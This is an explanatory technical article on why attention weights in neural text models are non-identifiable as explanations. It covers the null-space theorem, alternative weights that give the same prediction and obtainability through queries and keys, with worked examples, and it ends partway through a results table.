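# Different attention weights, same prediction: the non-identifiability of attention-based explanations

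## Attention weights and the claim that they explain a prediction

Attention is a neural network component that combines a sequence of vectors into one by taking a weighted average, with weights computed anew for each input. In models that process text, each weight belongs to a word or piece of a word. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have displayed these weights as heatmaps, which colour each word by its weight, to show which words a model relied on. Such explanations are non-identifiable because, on many inputs, very different weights produce the same or nearly the same output, so the output does not determine a single heatmap. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued, partly for this reason, that attention weights do not explain predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) disputed the inference in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022),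 in *Is Attention Explanation?*, reviewed the large literature that followed and found that its contributors, who came from several research areas, often did not cite one another.

### How a model computes attention weights

A language-processing model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers learned during training. In many models, an encoder then revises these vectors so that each also reflects the surrounding text. Attention then uses a scoring function to compare each token's vector with another vector, the query, and produce one score per token. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so the weights are positive and sum to one. The model multiplies each token's value vector by the token's weight, adds up the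 products and passes the sum to its remaining layers.

Suppose that the tokens "a", "dull" and "film" receive the scores 0, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The value vector for "dull" therefore gets about two thirds of the weight in the average. Researchers describe this by saying that the model "attends" mostly to that word.

Attention came out of machine translation. Earlier neural translation systems compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and their quality fell sharply as sentences grew longer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) kept one vector for every source word and computed a new weighted average of these vectors for each word of the translation. A small neural network, trained together with the rest of the system, produced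 the scores that determined the weights.

Most of the early experiments on attention as explanation used a simpler descendant of this design, a text classifier with a single attention layer. Its encoder is a bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network, which processes tokens one at a time and updates a vector, its hidden state, at each step. The bidirectional version runs one LSTM from left to right and another from right to left, and joins their two states at each position. For a text of $T$ tokens this gives hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_T$. With a query $q$, the rest of the model is

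$$s_t = u^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 q), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} \exp(s_j)},$$

$$h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha).$$

Here $s_t$ is the score of token $t$, $\alpha_t$ is its attention weight, and $u$, $W_1$, $W_2$ and $\theta$ are learned parameters. The hidden states are the value vectors. The function $\sigma$ converts the classifier's raw output into probabilities, and $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. In question answering, the query $q$ encodes the question. A classifier of single texts has no second text to encode, so the term $W_2 q$ can drop out. Some models replace this additive score with a scaled dot product, $h_t \cdot q / \sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the length of the hidden state. Jain and Wallace tried both and got generally comparable results.

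The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has no recurrent encoder. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built it from attention heads, each of which derives three vectors from every token's vector $x_i$ by multiplying it with three learned matrices: a query $q_i = x_i W^Q$, a key $k_i = x_i W^K$ and a value vector $v_i = x_i W^V$. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and the head's output at position $i$, are

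$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} v_j,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the keys. Dot products tend to grow with $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues divided by its square root because they suspected that large scores push the softmax into regions where its gradients become extremely small. The query and key matrices affect the scores only through their product $W^Q (W^K)^\top$, the score matrix, since $q_i \cdot k_j = x_i W^Q (W^K)^\top x_j^\top$. A transformer that generates text also sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero.

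One set of attention weights covers more of the recurrent classifier than of a transformer. In the recurrent classifier, all information reaches the output layer through a single weighted average, with one weight per token. A transformer layer runs several attention heads in parallel and combines their outputs with another learned matrix. The original transformer encoder had six layers of eight heads, so it produced 48 tables of weights for a single sentence, each with a row for every token. Each layer also adds its input to its output through a residual connection, so information about a token can reach later layers without passing through any head's weighted average.

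### Reading a heatmap as an explanation

Bahdanau and colleagues plotted their weights as a grid, with English source words along one side, their French translation along the other, and each weight as a shade of grey. When the system translated "European Economic Area", the weight for the French "zone" was on "Area", and the weights for the next French words moved back through the English phrase one word at a time. The researchers read such plots as showing which source positions "were considered more important" for each translated word. This reading suits translation because a translator could draw a similar grid by hand and compare the two.

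In classification, the heatmap has a different use, which is to explain the model's prediction. Jain and Wallace show the attention weights of a recurrent classifier on a hostile film review containing the words "what a waste of time". The output is 0.01, where 0 means negative and 1 means positive, and the word "waste" stands out on the heatmap. A reader naturally concludes that "waste" was largely responsible for the output. Bibal and colleagues call this kind of explanation local because it concerns one decision, whereas a global explanation concerns the behaviour of the model as a whole.

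The conclusion assumes that a large weight in the average means a large influence on the prediction. It also assumes that the hidden state at the position of "waste" represents the word "waste", although a bidirectional LSTM can place information from the entire review in every hidden state. The heatmap colours words using weights that apply to hidden states, and Jain and Wallace suspected that this mismatch accounted for much of the trouble they found with recurrent encoders.

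Claims that attention reveals a model's reasons were common in the 2010s but varied in strength. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), which describes an image-captioning system, lists the ability to visualize what the model "sees" as one advantage of attention. Vaswani and colleagues offered interpretability only as a possible side benefit of the transformer. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), Li, Monroe and Jurafsky wrote that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Jain and Wallace, who were later critics of such claims, cite these words as a summary of the common view. The original sentence, however, qualifies the claim as true at least for tasks that model an alignment between inputs and outputs, such as translation or summarization, and sentiment classification is not such a task. Jain and Wallace also concede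 that one of them had presented attention as a source of interpretability.

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) made a more developed claim in medicine. In *RETAIN*, they trained a model to predict heart failure from the health records of about 264,000 patients, with some 14 million visits, and proposed to find the visits that contribute to a prediction by looking for the largest attention weights. Their design addresses the mismatch between words and hidden states. A linear map with no recurrence turns each visit into its value vector, and the recurrent networks compute only the weights, so each weight applies to one visit. Even so, they held that the visit weight alone indicates which visit is influential "but not why". The explanation they recommended to clinicians therefore traces a prediction to a particular diagnosis or drug by multiplying together the visit weight, a second set of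 attention weights over the components of the visit's vector, the learned representation of the diagnosis or drug, and the parameters of the output layer.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

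Usefulness does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, although none of the heatmaps would show what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether a heatmap matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the heatmap. A human reader would pick out "waste" as the key word in the film review, but this is evidence only that the heatmap is plausible.

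### The exclusivity premise and its two measures

One proposed test of faithfulness is whether other attention weights would have changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace stated that if attention faithfully explains predictions, alternative weights ought to produce corresponding changes in the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter described this as a premise that explanatory attention weights must be "exclusive" given a prediction. In the form relevant here, the exclusivity premise is that attention weights explain a prediction only if very different weights would have changed it. For the film review, Jain and Wallace found weights that favour the word "was" and still give an output of 0.01. Under this premise, the original heatmap therefore does not explain the prediction.

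To apply the premise, an investigator has to say how different the weights are and how far the prediction moved. The usual measure for predictions is the total variation distance (TVD), half the sum of the absolute differences between two output distributions:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{c} |\hat{y}_{1c} - \hat{y}_{2c}|,$$

where $c$ runs over the possible classes. It ranges from 0 to 1. With two classes whose probabilities sum to one, it equals the change in the probability of either class, so a move from 0.01 to 0.02 is a TVD of 0.01. A small TVD does not guarantee the same decision, since a move from 0.49 to 0.51 is a TVD of only 0.02 and can flip the predicted class.

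For the weights, both sides of the 2019 exchange used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). It compares each of two attention distributions with their mean $\bar{\alpha} = (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2} \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_1 \| \bar{\alpha}) + \frac{1}{2} \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_2 \| \bar{\alpha}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \| r) = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{r_t}.$$

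The JSD is 0 when the weights are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2 (about 0.69) when no token has weight in both distributions. For a text of two tokens, the JSD between equal weights and weights of 1 and 0 is about 0.22. The JSD does not depend on what the tokens mean or where they appear. Shifting all the weight from "waste" to the neighbouring "a" gives a JSD of 0.69, and so does shifting it to the first word of the review.

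### Three questions about identifiability

Attention weights are identifiable if what an observer knows determines them uniquely. Discussions of attention often don't specify what the observer knows, so asking whether the weights are identifiable can mean at least three different things.

An observer who knows a head's value vectors and output on one input can determine its attention weights only if no other non-negative weights summing to one give the same average of those vectors. Whether other such weights exist is a question of linear algebra, and the model's later layers don't affect the answer.

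An observer who knows the final prediction, and everything about the model except its attention weights on this input, may still be unable to determine those weights. The two-class classifier depends on the head output $h_\alpha$ only through its projection onto $\theta$, so many different head outputs can lead to the same probability. If the rest of the model is fixed, weights that give the same head output also give the same prediction, so matching the prediction is a weaker requirement than matching the head output. Researchers who test predictions usually also allow a small TVD, which admits still more alternatives.

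In the third case, an observer knows a model's prediction for every possible text but not its parameters. The question is whether two models could make all the same predictions and yet compute different attention weights. An investigator can no longer choose alternative weights by hand for a single text, as in the two previous cases, because one set of parameters must generate the weights for every text through the scoring function. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised this difference as an objection to Jain and Wallace, who had computed separate alternative weights for each input without showing that any trained model would produce them.

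Whether other attention weights would give the same prediction on a single text is a separate question from whether another model could attend differently and make the same predictions on every text. Each text might allow alternative weights even if no single set of parameters produces them all. Two models might also make the same predictions on every text with different attention weights because their value vectors differ too, even though, with either model's value vectors held fixed, no other weights would give the same prediction on any text.

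Jacovi and Goldberg found a related division in how researchers test for faithfulness. Some researchers assume that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jacovi and Goldberg place Jain and Wallace's alternative heatmaps under this assumption. Others assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which is closer to Wiegreffe and Pinter's approach. Alternative weights for one film review are relevant to the first assumption, but testing the second requires a second model.

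## Why different weights can give the same output

Suppose that a classifier with a single attention layer reads the three-token film review "brilliant funny film" and computes the probability that it is positive. The classifier takes the dot product of its parameter vector $\theta$ with the weighted average of the value vectors. It would get the same number by taking the dot product of $\theta$ with each value vector first and averaging afterwards:

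$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t \, (\theta \cdot h_t).$$

In *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, Sun and Lu (2020) call $\theta \cdot h_t$ the polarity score of token $t$. If a token with a polarity score of 4 had all the attention weight, the whole review would get a score of 4.

Suppose the polarity scores are 4 for "brilliant", 2 for "funny" and 0 for "film", and the attention weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The review's score is then 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.8, which $\sigma$ converts into a probability of about 0.94. Weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0 give the same score, 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2.8, and therefore the same probability. However, a heatmap of the first weights would colour "brilliant" most strongly, while a heatmap of the second would colour "funny" most strongly and leave "film" blank. The JSD between the two sets of weights is about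 0.13.

Any change that leads to alternative weights has to meet two conditions here. It must sum to zero, so that the weights still sum to one, and it must leave the score at 2.8. Only multiples of (1, −2, 1) meet both. Taking two units of weight from "funny" costs 4 points of score, and giving one unit each to "brilliant" and "film" brings the 4 points back. The alternative weights therefore have the form

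$$(0.6 + t,\; 0.2 - 2t,\; 0.2 + t),$$

and since no weight can be negative, $t$ must lie between −0.2 and 0.1. These weights form a line segment. At one end are the weights (0.4, 0.6, 0), and at the other are (0.7, 0, 0.3), which give "funny" nothing at all. The JSD between the two ends is 0.33. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so no model could compute the ends themselves, but every point between them has positive weights throughout. The weights (0.41, 0.58, 0.01), for example, also give a score of 2.8.

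The weights can vary more freely in longer texts, because the number of weights grows while the number of conditions stays at two. A text of $T$ tokens has at least $T - 2$ independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting a two-class prediction. Sun and Lu trained their classifiers on film-review sentences averaging 18 tokens and on full reviews averaging 183, so texts of these lengths would have at least 16 and 181 such directions. With $C$ classes, a prediction depends on $C - 1$ differences between class scores, so at least $T - C$ directions remain.

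With a tolerance of 0.01 in TVD, the review's score can range from about 2.63 to 3.00. The line segment widens into a strip that covers about 11 percent of the triangle of all possible weights for three tokens. "Funny" can now have up to 0.69 of the weight, and the largest JSD on that side of the strip rises from 0.13 to 0.16.

The strip is much wider when the prediction is more confident, because $\sigma$ is nearly flat at high scores. Suppose the polarity scores were doubled to 8, 4 and 0. The original weights would then give a score of 5.6 and a probability of 0.996, and any score above about 4.28 would be within the tolerance. The strip would cover about 43 percent of the triangle, including weights that put everything on "brilliant" and weights that put 0.93 on "funny" and 0.07 on "brilliant".

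### From a single score to a head's output

The output of the attention layer, before the classifier reduces it to one number, gives an observer more information about the weights than the prediction does. Suppose that the value vectors in the example are (4, 0) for "brilliant", (2, 1) for "funny" and (0, 0) for "film", and that $\theta$ is (1, 0). The polarity scores are still 4, 2 and 0. The original weights produce the output (2.8, 0.2), while the weights (0.4, 0.6, 0) produce (2.8, 0.6). Both outputs lead to the same prediction, but an observer who knows the output can recover the weights.

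The reason is geometric. Zhang, Li and colleagues point out in *How does Attention Affect the Model?* (2021) that attention always produces a point in the convex hull of the vectors it averages, the smallest convex region that contains them all. If three vectors in a plane do not lie on one line, their convex hull is a triangle, and exactly one set of weights on the corners produces each point in it.

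With a fourth token in the same plane, the weights are no longer unique. If the four value vectors are the corners of a square, the head can output the square's centre by averaging the two ends of either diagonal. The heatmaps for these two sets of weights would colour different pairs of tokens, and the JSD between them would be 0.69, the largest possible value, although the head's output is the same. Whether alternative weights exist therefore depends on the number of tokens relative to the number of components in each value vector.

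### The null-space theorem

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved this for transformers. Write the value vectors of the $T$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $V$, which has one column for each of the $d_v$ components of a value vector. If $\alpha$ is the row of attention weights at one position, the head's output there is $\alpha V$. Adding a change $\delta$ to the weights leaves the output as it was exactly when

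$$(\alpha + \delta)V = \alpha V, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \delta V = 0.$$

The changes that satisfy this equation form the null space. Its dimension is the number of rows of $V$ minus the rank of $V$, where the rank is the number of linearly independent rows. A matrix has as many linearly independent rows as linearly independent columns, so the rank cannot exceed the number of columns. This gives

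$$\dim\{\delta : \delta V = 0\} = T - \operatorname{rank}(V) \ge T - d_v \quad \text{if } T > d_v.$$

Brunner and colleagues also include the matrix that carries the head's output into the rest of the model. Multiplying by another matrix cannot raise the rank, so the bound still holds.

The new weights must also sum to one, so the components of $\delta$ must sum to zero. Appending a column of ones to $V$ adds this linear equation to the system. The enlarged matrix has $d_v + 1$ columns, so the solutions $\delta$ form a space of dimension at least $T - d_v - 1$.

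Brunner and colleagues summarize their result as applying to sequences longer than the head dimension. Because the weights must also sum to one, the sequence needs to be one token longer than that, and *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) states the condition as $T > d_v + 1$. For example, suppose two tokens have the single numbers 4 and 2 as their value vectors, so $T$ is 2 and $d_v$ is 1. The only changes to the weights that preserve the weighted sum are multiples of (1, −2), and these all change the total weight, so no alternative weights exist.

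The theorem gives only a minimum for the dimension of the null space, so it does not show that the weights on shorter texts are identifiable from the head's output. If two tokens have the same value vector, weight can move between them without changing the output, however short the text is. In practice, the actual dimension seems to be close to the minimum. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues trained a transformer with one encoder layer to classify film reviews. They computed the rank of the first head's matrix of value vectors after multiplying it by the head's share of the output matrix. The rank equalled the number of tokens up to 64, the head's value dimension, and stayed at 64 for longer reviews. They also object that the theorem's proof does not check whether a head could compute the alternative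 weights from its queries and keys.

BERT-base, a transformer encoder, has value vectors of length 64 and accepts up to 512 tokens. On a text of 128 tokens, a row of attention weights has 127 free dimensions because the weights must sum to one, and at least 63 of them have no effect on the head's output. At 512 tokens, at least 447 of the 511 free dimensions have no effect.

Current models process far longer texts, but their value vectors have not grown nearly as much. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained research models with 3 billion parameters on sequences of 262,144 tokens. One layer in four attends to the entire preceding text, and in one of the models the value vectors in these layers have length 128. A version with fewer, wider heads has value vectors of length 512 there. It was better at retrieving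 information from long texts, but the extra width hardly reduces the null space.

| Setting | Tokens | Value dimension | Dimensions that the head's output leaves free, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, medium-length text | 128 | 64 | 63 |
| BERT, longest text | 512 | 64 | 447 |
| 3-billion-parameter model, narrow heads | 262,144 | 128 | 262,015 |
| 3-billion-parameter model, wide heads | 262,144 | 512 | 261,631 |

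The figures for the 3-billion-parameter models apply to the last token of a full-length text. Because a text-generating model gives later tokens no weight, each position has one more weight than the one before. With value vectors of length 128, the theorem guarantees alternative weights only from position 130 onwards.

Many current models also have sliding-window layers, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. In Xiaomi's language model MiMo-V2.5-Pro, 60 of the 70 layers have a window of 128 tokens, and the value vectors also have length 128, according to akmaier's *Xiaomi at the Trillion-Parameter Table*. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that alternative weights exist in these 60 layers. In the other ten layers, which can attend to a context of a million tokens, almost every dimension is free. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the next version, which also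 has a sliding window of 128 tokens.

Some models do not require the weights to sum to one. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a sink bias, a learned number for each head that enters the denominator of the softmax and lets the head give little weight to every token. The token weights then sum to less than one, as if the rest went to an extra token whose value vector is zero. This adds one dimension, so the minimum becomes $T - d_v$. MiMo-V2.5-Pro also has a sink bias, but its sliding-window layers attend to 128 tokens and their value vectors have 128 components, so the minimum for those layers is still zero.

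### Keeping the weights non-negative

A null space with hundreds of dimensions does not by itself provide alternative weights, because adding a change from it to the original weights might make some of them negative. Brunner and colleagues deal with this by shrinking the change. Take any $\delta$ in the null space whose components sum to zero. Some of its components are negative, and these lower the weights of their tokens. Multiplying $\delta$ by a scaling factor $\lambda$ keeps every weight at or above zero as long as $\lambda$ does not exceed

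$$\lambda_{\max} = \min_{i \,:\, \delta_i < 0} \frac{\alpha_i}{|\delta_i|}.$$

A softmax gives every token a positive weight, so $\lambda_{\max}$ is greater than zero. Each $\lambda$ between zero and $\lambda_{\max}$ gives a different set of weights with the same output, so there are infinitely many such sets. In the review, $\delta$ = (1, −2, 1) lowers only the weight of "funny", so $\lambda_{\max}$ is 0.2 / 2 = 0.1. The opposite change, (−1, 2, −1), lowers the weights of "brilliant" (0.6) and "film" (0.2), so $\lambda_{\max}$ is the smaller of the two, 0.2. These two limits give the ends of the line segment.

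At $\lambda_{\max}$, at least one token's weight reaches zero. We can then drop that token, find a null-space change among the remaining tokens, and scale it up until another weight reaches zero. We can repeat this while more than $d_v + 1$ tokens remain, so every output of a head is a weighted average of at most $d_v + 1$ value vectors (Carathéodory's theorem). For BERT on a 512-token text, at most 65 tokens need nonzero weight to give exactly the same output. For the 3-billion-parameter model with narrow heads, 129 tokens out of 262,144 are enough. Mixing in a tiny share of the original weights makes every weight positive again without changing the output.

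How different the new heatmap looks depends on how the head had spread its weight. If a BERT head had weighted all 512 tokens equally, any weights that use only 65 of them would have a JSD of at least 0.49 from the original. If a few tokens already had nearly all the weight, the procedure might remove only tokens that were barely visible on the heatmap.

### When one token has most of the weight

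Brunner and colleagues note an exception for one-hot weights, which put all the weight on one token. Only that token's weight can be lowered, because the others are already zero. If every $\delta$ in the null space lowers some other token's weight, no alternative weights exist. Softmax weights are never exactly one-hot, but when they come close, most of the ratios $\alpha_i / |\delta_i|$ are tiny, so $\lambda_{\max}$ is usually tiny too.

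Suppose "brilliant" has a weight of 0.98 and "funny" and "film" have 0.01 each. The score is 3.94, which is 0.06 below the highest possible score of 4. Moving weight from "brilliant" to another token lowers the score by at least 2 points per unit of weight, because the next-highest polarity score is 2. Any weights that give the same score must therefore put at most 0.06 / 2 = 0.03 on the other two tokens combined and at least 0.97 on "brilliant", so their JSD from the original weights never exceeds about 0.006.

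The same reasoning applies to value vectors. Suppose that in some direction the top token's value vector lies further out than every other value vector, by at least $g$ and at most $G$. If the original weights put a share $\varepsilon$ on the other tokens, the head's output falls short of the top token's value vector by at most $\varepsilon G$ in this direction. Any alternative weights that put a share $\varepsilon'$ on the other tokens fall short by at least $\varepsilon' g$. The outputs are equal, so

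$$\varepsilon' \le \varepsilon \, \frac{G}{g}.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small and $g$ is not, the top token keeps almost all of its weight.

If "funny" instead has a weight of 0.98, and "brilliant" and "film" have 0.01 each, the weights are just as concentrated as before and the score is 2. Weights of 0 for "funny" and 0.5 each for "brilliant" and "film" also give a score of 2, although the JSD between the two sets of weights is about 0.64, close to the maximum. A mixture of "brilliant" and "film" can replace "funny" because its polarity score lies between theirs, whereas no mixture of the other tokens can replace "brilliant".

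When a head's weights are close to one-hot, how much they can change without changing the output depends partly on the top token's value vector. If that vector lies inside the convex hull of the other value vectors, some mixture of them equals it, and the head could produce the same output with the weight spread over different tokens. No such mixture exists if the vector is a corner of the convex hull of all the value vectors. Among distinct vectors, only one that is shorter than at least one of the others can be a weighted average of them. Distinct vectors of equal length are all corners, however many there are, because they lie on a sphere.

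This matters for BERT because many of its heads put much of their weight on the separator, a marker at the end of each sentence that does not correspond to any word. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, cite an analysis by Kobayashi and colleagues, who multiplied each value vector by its attention weight and measured the length of the result. The separator and punctuation contributed little. A token with a large weight can make a small contribution only if its value vector is short, so the separator's weight could plausibly move to other tokens without changing the output. However, a short vector can lie outside the convex hull of the others, and we cannot tell from these lengths whether the separator's does. The longest value vector is always a corner of the hull, so if a head puts nearly all its weight on a token with an unusually long value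 vector, the output nearly fixes the weights unless other value vectors lie close to that one.

### Exact and approximate equality

Alternative weights that preserve a head's output exactly also preserve the input to every later layer, so the value vectors and null spaces in those layers don't change. An investigator could therefore change the weights in all 144 heads of BERT-base at once without changing the prediction, as long as each change lies in the null space of its own head.

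Attention weights must satisfy $d_v + 1$ conditions to preserve a head's output, but only two to preserve a two-class prediction in a classifier with a single attention layer. Alternative weights that preserve the prediction therefore exist even for a sentence of 18 tokens, which is much too short for the null-space theorem to apply to value vectors of length 64 or 128. The conditions for preserving a transformer's prediction can't be counted this simply, because the later layers are nonlinear and information also bypasses each head.

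Rows of a trained model's matrices are rarely exact combinations of one another, and rounding makes exact equality hard to distinguish from approximate equality. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026), a study of unusually large activations in transformers, calls the strict null space "brittle for learned matrices" and instead uses directions that a matrix maps almost to zero. The matrices in that study are learned parameters, but the same problem arises with value vectors. A singular value measures how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in a particular direction, and a value of zero marks a direction in the null space. Bhardwaj and colleagues also needed a threshold to compute the rank in their experiment, counting only the singular values above it.

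Near-zero singular values allow different weights to give almost the same output, even when a text is too short for them to give exactly the same output. If the value vector of "funny" changes from (2, 1) to (2, 0.01), the three value vectors still form a triangle, although a very thin one, so the output of the attention layer still determines the weights exactly. But replacing the original weights with (0.4, 0.6, 0) now moves the output by only 0.004, which someone measuring to two decimal places could easily miss.

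A small change in a head's output can cause a large change in the prediction. If a later layer multiplied the second component by 1,000 and added it to the score, the difference of 0.004 would shift the score by 4, enough to move a probability from 0.12 to 0.88. An investigator who finds that two head outputs are approximately equal therefore still has to run the rest of the model to check the prediction.

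Naim and Asher argue that, with finite precision, small variations in the weights should not be expected to affect predictions, and that they do not threaten attention as an explanation. They see a problem when weights that differ greatly lead to the same prediction. How much the weights can differ depends heavily on how much the prediction is allowed to change. When "brilliant" had a weight of 0.98, keeping the score exactly the same required a weight of at least 0.97. If the probability may differ by 0.01, the weight can fall to about 0.75.

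## Which alternative weights the model could compute, and which part of the weights matters

The null-space theorem lets an investigator choose attention weights freely. A transformer head, however, computes its weights from queries and keys, and it cannot produce every table of weights this way. In 2021, Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore required alternative weights to be obtainable, meaning that some queries and keys of the head's size would produce them.

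For a text of $T$ tokens, a head's scores form a table $S$ with $T$ rows and $T$ columns, where row $i$ holds the scores that position $i$ gives to all the tokens. The table is the product of the queries and the keys, which have $d_k$ components each, so its rank is at most $d_k$. The softmax gives the same weights if every score in a row rises by the same amount. An investigator can therefore work back from weights to scores, up to one constant $c_i$ per row:

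$$S_{ij} = \ln \alpha_{ij} + c_i.$$

A table of weights is obtainable if some choice of the constants gives $S$ a rank of $d_k$ or less.

Suppose that each key is a single number ($d_k = 1$) and that at one position a head gives "brilliant", "funny" and "film" the weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Because "funny" and "film" have equal weights there, their keys must be equal, so they must also have equal weights at every other position. Weights of 0.41, 0.58 and 0.01 would preserve the review's score, but they require different keys for "funny" and "film". New keys would also change the weights at other positions, and those changes would have to preserve the outputs there.

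For short texts, with $T \le d_k + 1$, the condition excludes no tables, because the constants can turn one column of $S$ into zeros, which leaves only $T - 1$ columns. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) had proved a similar result. If the keys have at least as many components as the text has tokens, and the token vectors are linearly independent, then suitable query and key matrices can produce any table of positive weights. With smaller keys, some tables cannot be produced.

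Bhardwaj and colleagues first considered a head that uses its raw scores as weights, without a softmax. They proved that such a head always has obtainable alternatives when the text has more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions. To prove this, they took $d_k$ rows from which all the others can be built and added a null-space change to each. They then rebuilt the remaining rows from the changed ones with the same linear combinations, so the rank does not rise and every row changes only within the null space.

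This construction fails with a softmax, because the logarithms of the weights must then have low rank. Bhardwaj and colleagues postulate that in this case weights become more identifiable as keys get smaller, and they support this with an experiment. They built 1,000 random tables of alternative weights for each of a set of film reviews, which were 66 to 128 tokens long. The head had keys of length 64, and every table required scores of rank higher than 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

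The experiment is weak evidence that the model could compute no alternative weights. A random table almost always has the highest rank its size allows, so sampling would almost always miss the low-rank tables even if there were infinitely many of them, just as a random point in a plane almost never falls on a given line.

### Counting free directions against equations

A count shows more directly how much the key dimension matters. The queries and keys for one text contain $2Td_k$ numbers, but some of these are redundant. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by a matching inverse leaves every score as it was, which accounts for $d_k^2$ of them. Adding the same vector to every key only adds a constant to each row of scores, which accounts for another $d_k$. For texts with more than $d_k$ tokens, obtainable tables can therefore vary in $d_k(2T - 1 - d_k)$ independent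 directions. Preserving the head's output imposes $d_v$ equations at each of $T$ positions, so the surplus of directions over equations is

$$d_k(2T - 1 - d_k) - T d_v.$$

In BERT and most other transformers, key and value vectors have the same length $d$, so the surplus is $d(T - 1 - d)$. This is positive when $T > d + 1$, which is also when the null-space theorem guarantees alternatives. Without the obtainability condition, the surplus would be $T(T - 1 - d)$, so the condition leaves a fraction $d/T$ of it. For a BERT head, that is 4,032 of 8,064 directions on a text of 128 tokens and 28,608 of 228,864 on a text of 512 tokens.

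The original weights satisfy all the equations, so when there are more directions than equations, other solutions must exist nearby, except in special cases where the equations behave irregularly. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran their sampling experiment with keys and value vectors of length 64, so alternative weights that the model could compute should exist for nearly all of their reviews. Counting directions and equations does not show how different the heatmaps could look.

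If the keys have at most half as many entries as the value vectors, the surplus is negative for texts of any length. This supports the postulate. A negative surplus makes alternatives unlikely but doesn't rule them out, because some equations might be redundant, or a distant table might happen to satisfy them all.

The count assumes that the head's output is known at every position, which is how Bhardwaj and colleagues define identifiability. Their own classifier uses only the encoder's output for the first token, so with one layer, only the first row of the table affects the prediction. The scores in a single row have a rank of at most one, so keys of length 1 are enough to produce any weights in that row. The condition therefore does not rule out any alternative weights for it. If the keys must stay as they are, however, an investigator can change the row only through its query. That gives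 $d_k$ free numbers against $d_v$ equations, which leaves no surplus in BERT.

The count also lets the queries and keys vary freely for one text, but a trained model computes them for all texts from the same parameters. *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) studies when a network's outputs on all inputs determine its score matrices.

The rank condition is less restrictive if the weights only have to be approximately right. If the keys are spaced around a circle, two components are enough for each query to put almost all its weight on any one token, provided the queries have large enough magnitude. In *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021) proved a more general result for tables with few nonzero weights in each row and column. A head with fixed parameters can approximate any such table given a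 suitable input, and the number of key components it needs grows only with the logarithm of the text length. The constants in their bound are large, though. For a 512-token table with one nonzero weight per row, approximated so that all other weights stay below 1 percent of that weight, their bound gives about 11,300 components per key.

### Separating the key and value dimensions

Bhardwaj and colleagues proposed two architectures with more identifiable weights. One shortens the keys and queries and keeps the value vectors at 64 components. The other lengthens the value vectors to 512 components, the maximum number of tokens in their experiments. This second design adds the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them, because concatenation in a standard transformer ties the length of the value vectors to the number of heads.

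They trained one-layer classifiers of both kinds on ten datasets, with key lengths from 1 to 256. The table gives test accuracy in percent for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Keys 64, values 64 (standard) | Keys 1, values 64 | Keys 64, values 512 | Keys 1, values 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 80.3 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 88.8 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 57.4 | 64.3 | 59.2 | 59.9 |
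| Inference between sentences (SNLI) | 65.9 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Question topics (Yahoo) | 61.6 | 69.5 | 68.8 | 69.7 |
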